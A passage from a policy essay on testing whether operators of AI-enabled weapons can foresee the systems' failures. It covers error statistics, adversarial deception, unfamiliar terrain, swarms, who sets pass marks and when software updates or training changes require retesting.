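Rare errors cause a further difficulty. If a recogniser mislabels one vehicle in 200, then 300 randomly chosen engagements with one vehicle each will contain 1.5 failures on average. The chance that they contain none is

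0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

In that case crew B would get a perfect score. To see 20 failures, testers would need about 4,000 engagements, which would take more than 130 hours at two minutes each.

Testers can save time by choosing scenarios in which the weapon fails. To show with 95% confidence that a crew foresees at least 90% of the failures in a given condition, they need the crew to foresee 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. Six conditions would require at least 174 failures, mixed with perhaps twice as many successes. That would take two or three days in a simulator, which seems reasonable for a weapon that an army will use for years.

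A crew that meets so many failures will become more suspicious than it would be in service, so its score may be too good. Testers should also recalculate the results for the real failure rate. If one engagement in 200 involved a failure, crew A, with the same habits, would give about 50 false alarms and only four or five correct warnings in every 1,000 engagements. About one warning in 12 would be right, and the crew might soon stop giving warnings. Most importantly, testers can choose only failures that somebody has already found.

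### What the test would miss

An enemy can deliberately create situations that cause an AI weapon to make mistakes. Buchan describes attackers changing a school bus's appearance so that an AI system misidentifies it as a military transport vehicle. If a trick like that works in one situation in 10,000, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every day. Soldiers playing the enemy can try some tricks on the crews, but the results will go out of date when the real enemy changes tactics.

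Unfamiliar places pose a similar problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a weapon whose developers trained it on data from many landscapes but tested it only in temperate parts of Europe. It may perform worse in the tropics. A crew that has learned from the European results can't be expected to predict the tropical ones, but it can be expected to recognize that it can't predict them. Testers could include some scenarios from outside the tested range, allow "don't know" as an answer, and count a confident prediction in those scenarios as a mistake even if it turned out to be right.

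Testers can reproduce fatigue to some extent by running the test at four in the morning after a long watch. They cannot easily reproduce weeks of boredom before a single minute of danger, especially in a test that fits a hundred engagements into a day. They also cannot make a crew believe that a missile is really coming. A crew that passes may therefore still fail in battle. A bad result is more informative, because a crew that cannot foresee the weapon's failures when rested and unhurried is very unlikely to foresee them in combat.

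For swarms, it is unclear what a representative set of scenarios would be. If each of 40 drones can be in open ground, under trees or in smoke, there are 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion, even ignoring how the drones affect one another. Crews could predict something simpler, such as whether any drone will strike outside the permitted area. But no feasible number of trials would show that they could do this in general, so a reviewer might have to limit the size of the swarm or refuse approval.

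### Who sets the pass mark?

The law sets no numerical threshold for how well operators must understand a weapon, so someone would have to choose one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* says that current certification procedures offer little clarity on measures specific to AI. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that test pilots, who have long used rating scales to assess aircraft, do not yet have one designed for aircraft with AI.

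It seems best for the legal reviewers, with advice from statisticians, to set the pass mark for a test of operators' understanding before anyone has seen the results, and for an independent test agency to run the test. The manufacturer wants to sell the weapon, and the training unit would be assessing its own teaching. Procurement officials are better placed than either. According to SIPRI (2026), procurement is the phase at which states specify requirements for human–machine interaction and conduct legal reviews, so officials could write the test into the contract. But they are usually under pressure to deliver on time.

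A state that imports a weapon would have to repeat the test with its own operators. Buchan stresses that a buyer cannot rely on the seller's legal review or on another state's. The seller's test of operators would transfer even less well, because the buyer's crews may use a translated manual and take a shorter training course.

The pass mark also has to account for the weapon's own failure rate. Suppose a crew passes if the weapon fails in at most 2% of the engagements the crew lets through. Crew A narrowly misses this mark, at 2.6%. If the weapon's own failure rate dropped from 20% to 5%, the same crew would pass, at about 0.6%. But if the rate dropped below 2%, crew B would pass too, even though its understanding of the weapon had not improved.

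Whether crew B should then pass depends on whether the remaining failures follow a pattern. If they are thinly scattered with no pattern, nobody could foresee them, and it is reasonable to expect the weapon to work. If they all involve lorries at dusk, sending the weapon over a road at dusk is unreasonable. Reviewers should therefore set a pass mark for each condition as well as for the average.

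A reviewer would not have to ban a weapon because its crew failed a test of understanding. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist. A prediction test would show whether commanders can apply the checklist when the weather is only fairly bad. If they can't, the reviewer could tighten the conditions or ask for a longer training course.

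A similar idea came up at an expert meeting in Sydney in 2023. Buchan reports that a number of participants saw a need to ensure that users and their legal advisers understood the conditions for which reviewers had assessed the weapon. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third meeting, where governments presented their national review practices to one another. They could compare pass marks in the same way without disclosing any particular weapon's results.

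### When people need a new test

Lawyers disagree about which changes to a weapon require a new review, and the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) lists the question among the main challenges. The ICRC requires a new review if a change, including one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Buchan would require one only after a material change, which would not include making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle, including during service.

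An update's size matters less for operators than where it moves the system's errors. A lawyer could easily have mistaken the previous section's invented update for a harmless improvement, although it doubled the mistakes of operators who had not been retrained. Any update that creates errors in a condition where operators rely on the system should lead to retesting the operators, even if the software passes its own test.

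This test can be much shorter than the first one. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored scenarios and pick out the ones where only the new version fails. Crews then need to predict the weapon's behavior only in the affected conditions, which might take a couple of hours. Retraining the model should also count as a change, even if the data stay the same.

Frequent updates would make even short tests a burden, so an army might do better to install several updates at once. No test of operators could keep up with a weapon that goes on learning during a mission. Sanders and Copeland call for continuing legal review of such weapons, but operators would not learn from that review what the weapon had learned in the last hour, which is a good reason to switch off the learning before launch.

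Operators may also need a new test even if the software has not changed. The army may have changed the display, cut the training course from three weeks to one, given the weapon to reservists or sent it to another continent. The US Army, for example, cut Patriot training after the 1991 Gulf War, and a reviewer who watched only for changes to the equipment would have had no reason to review the weapon again.
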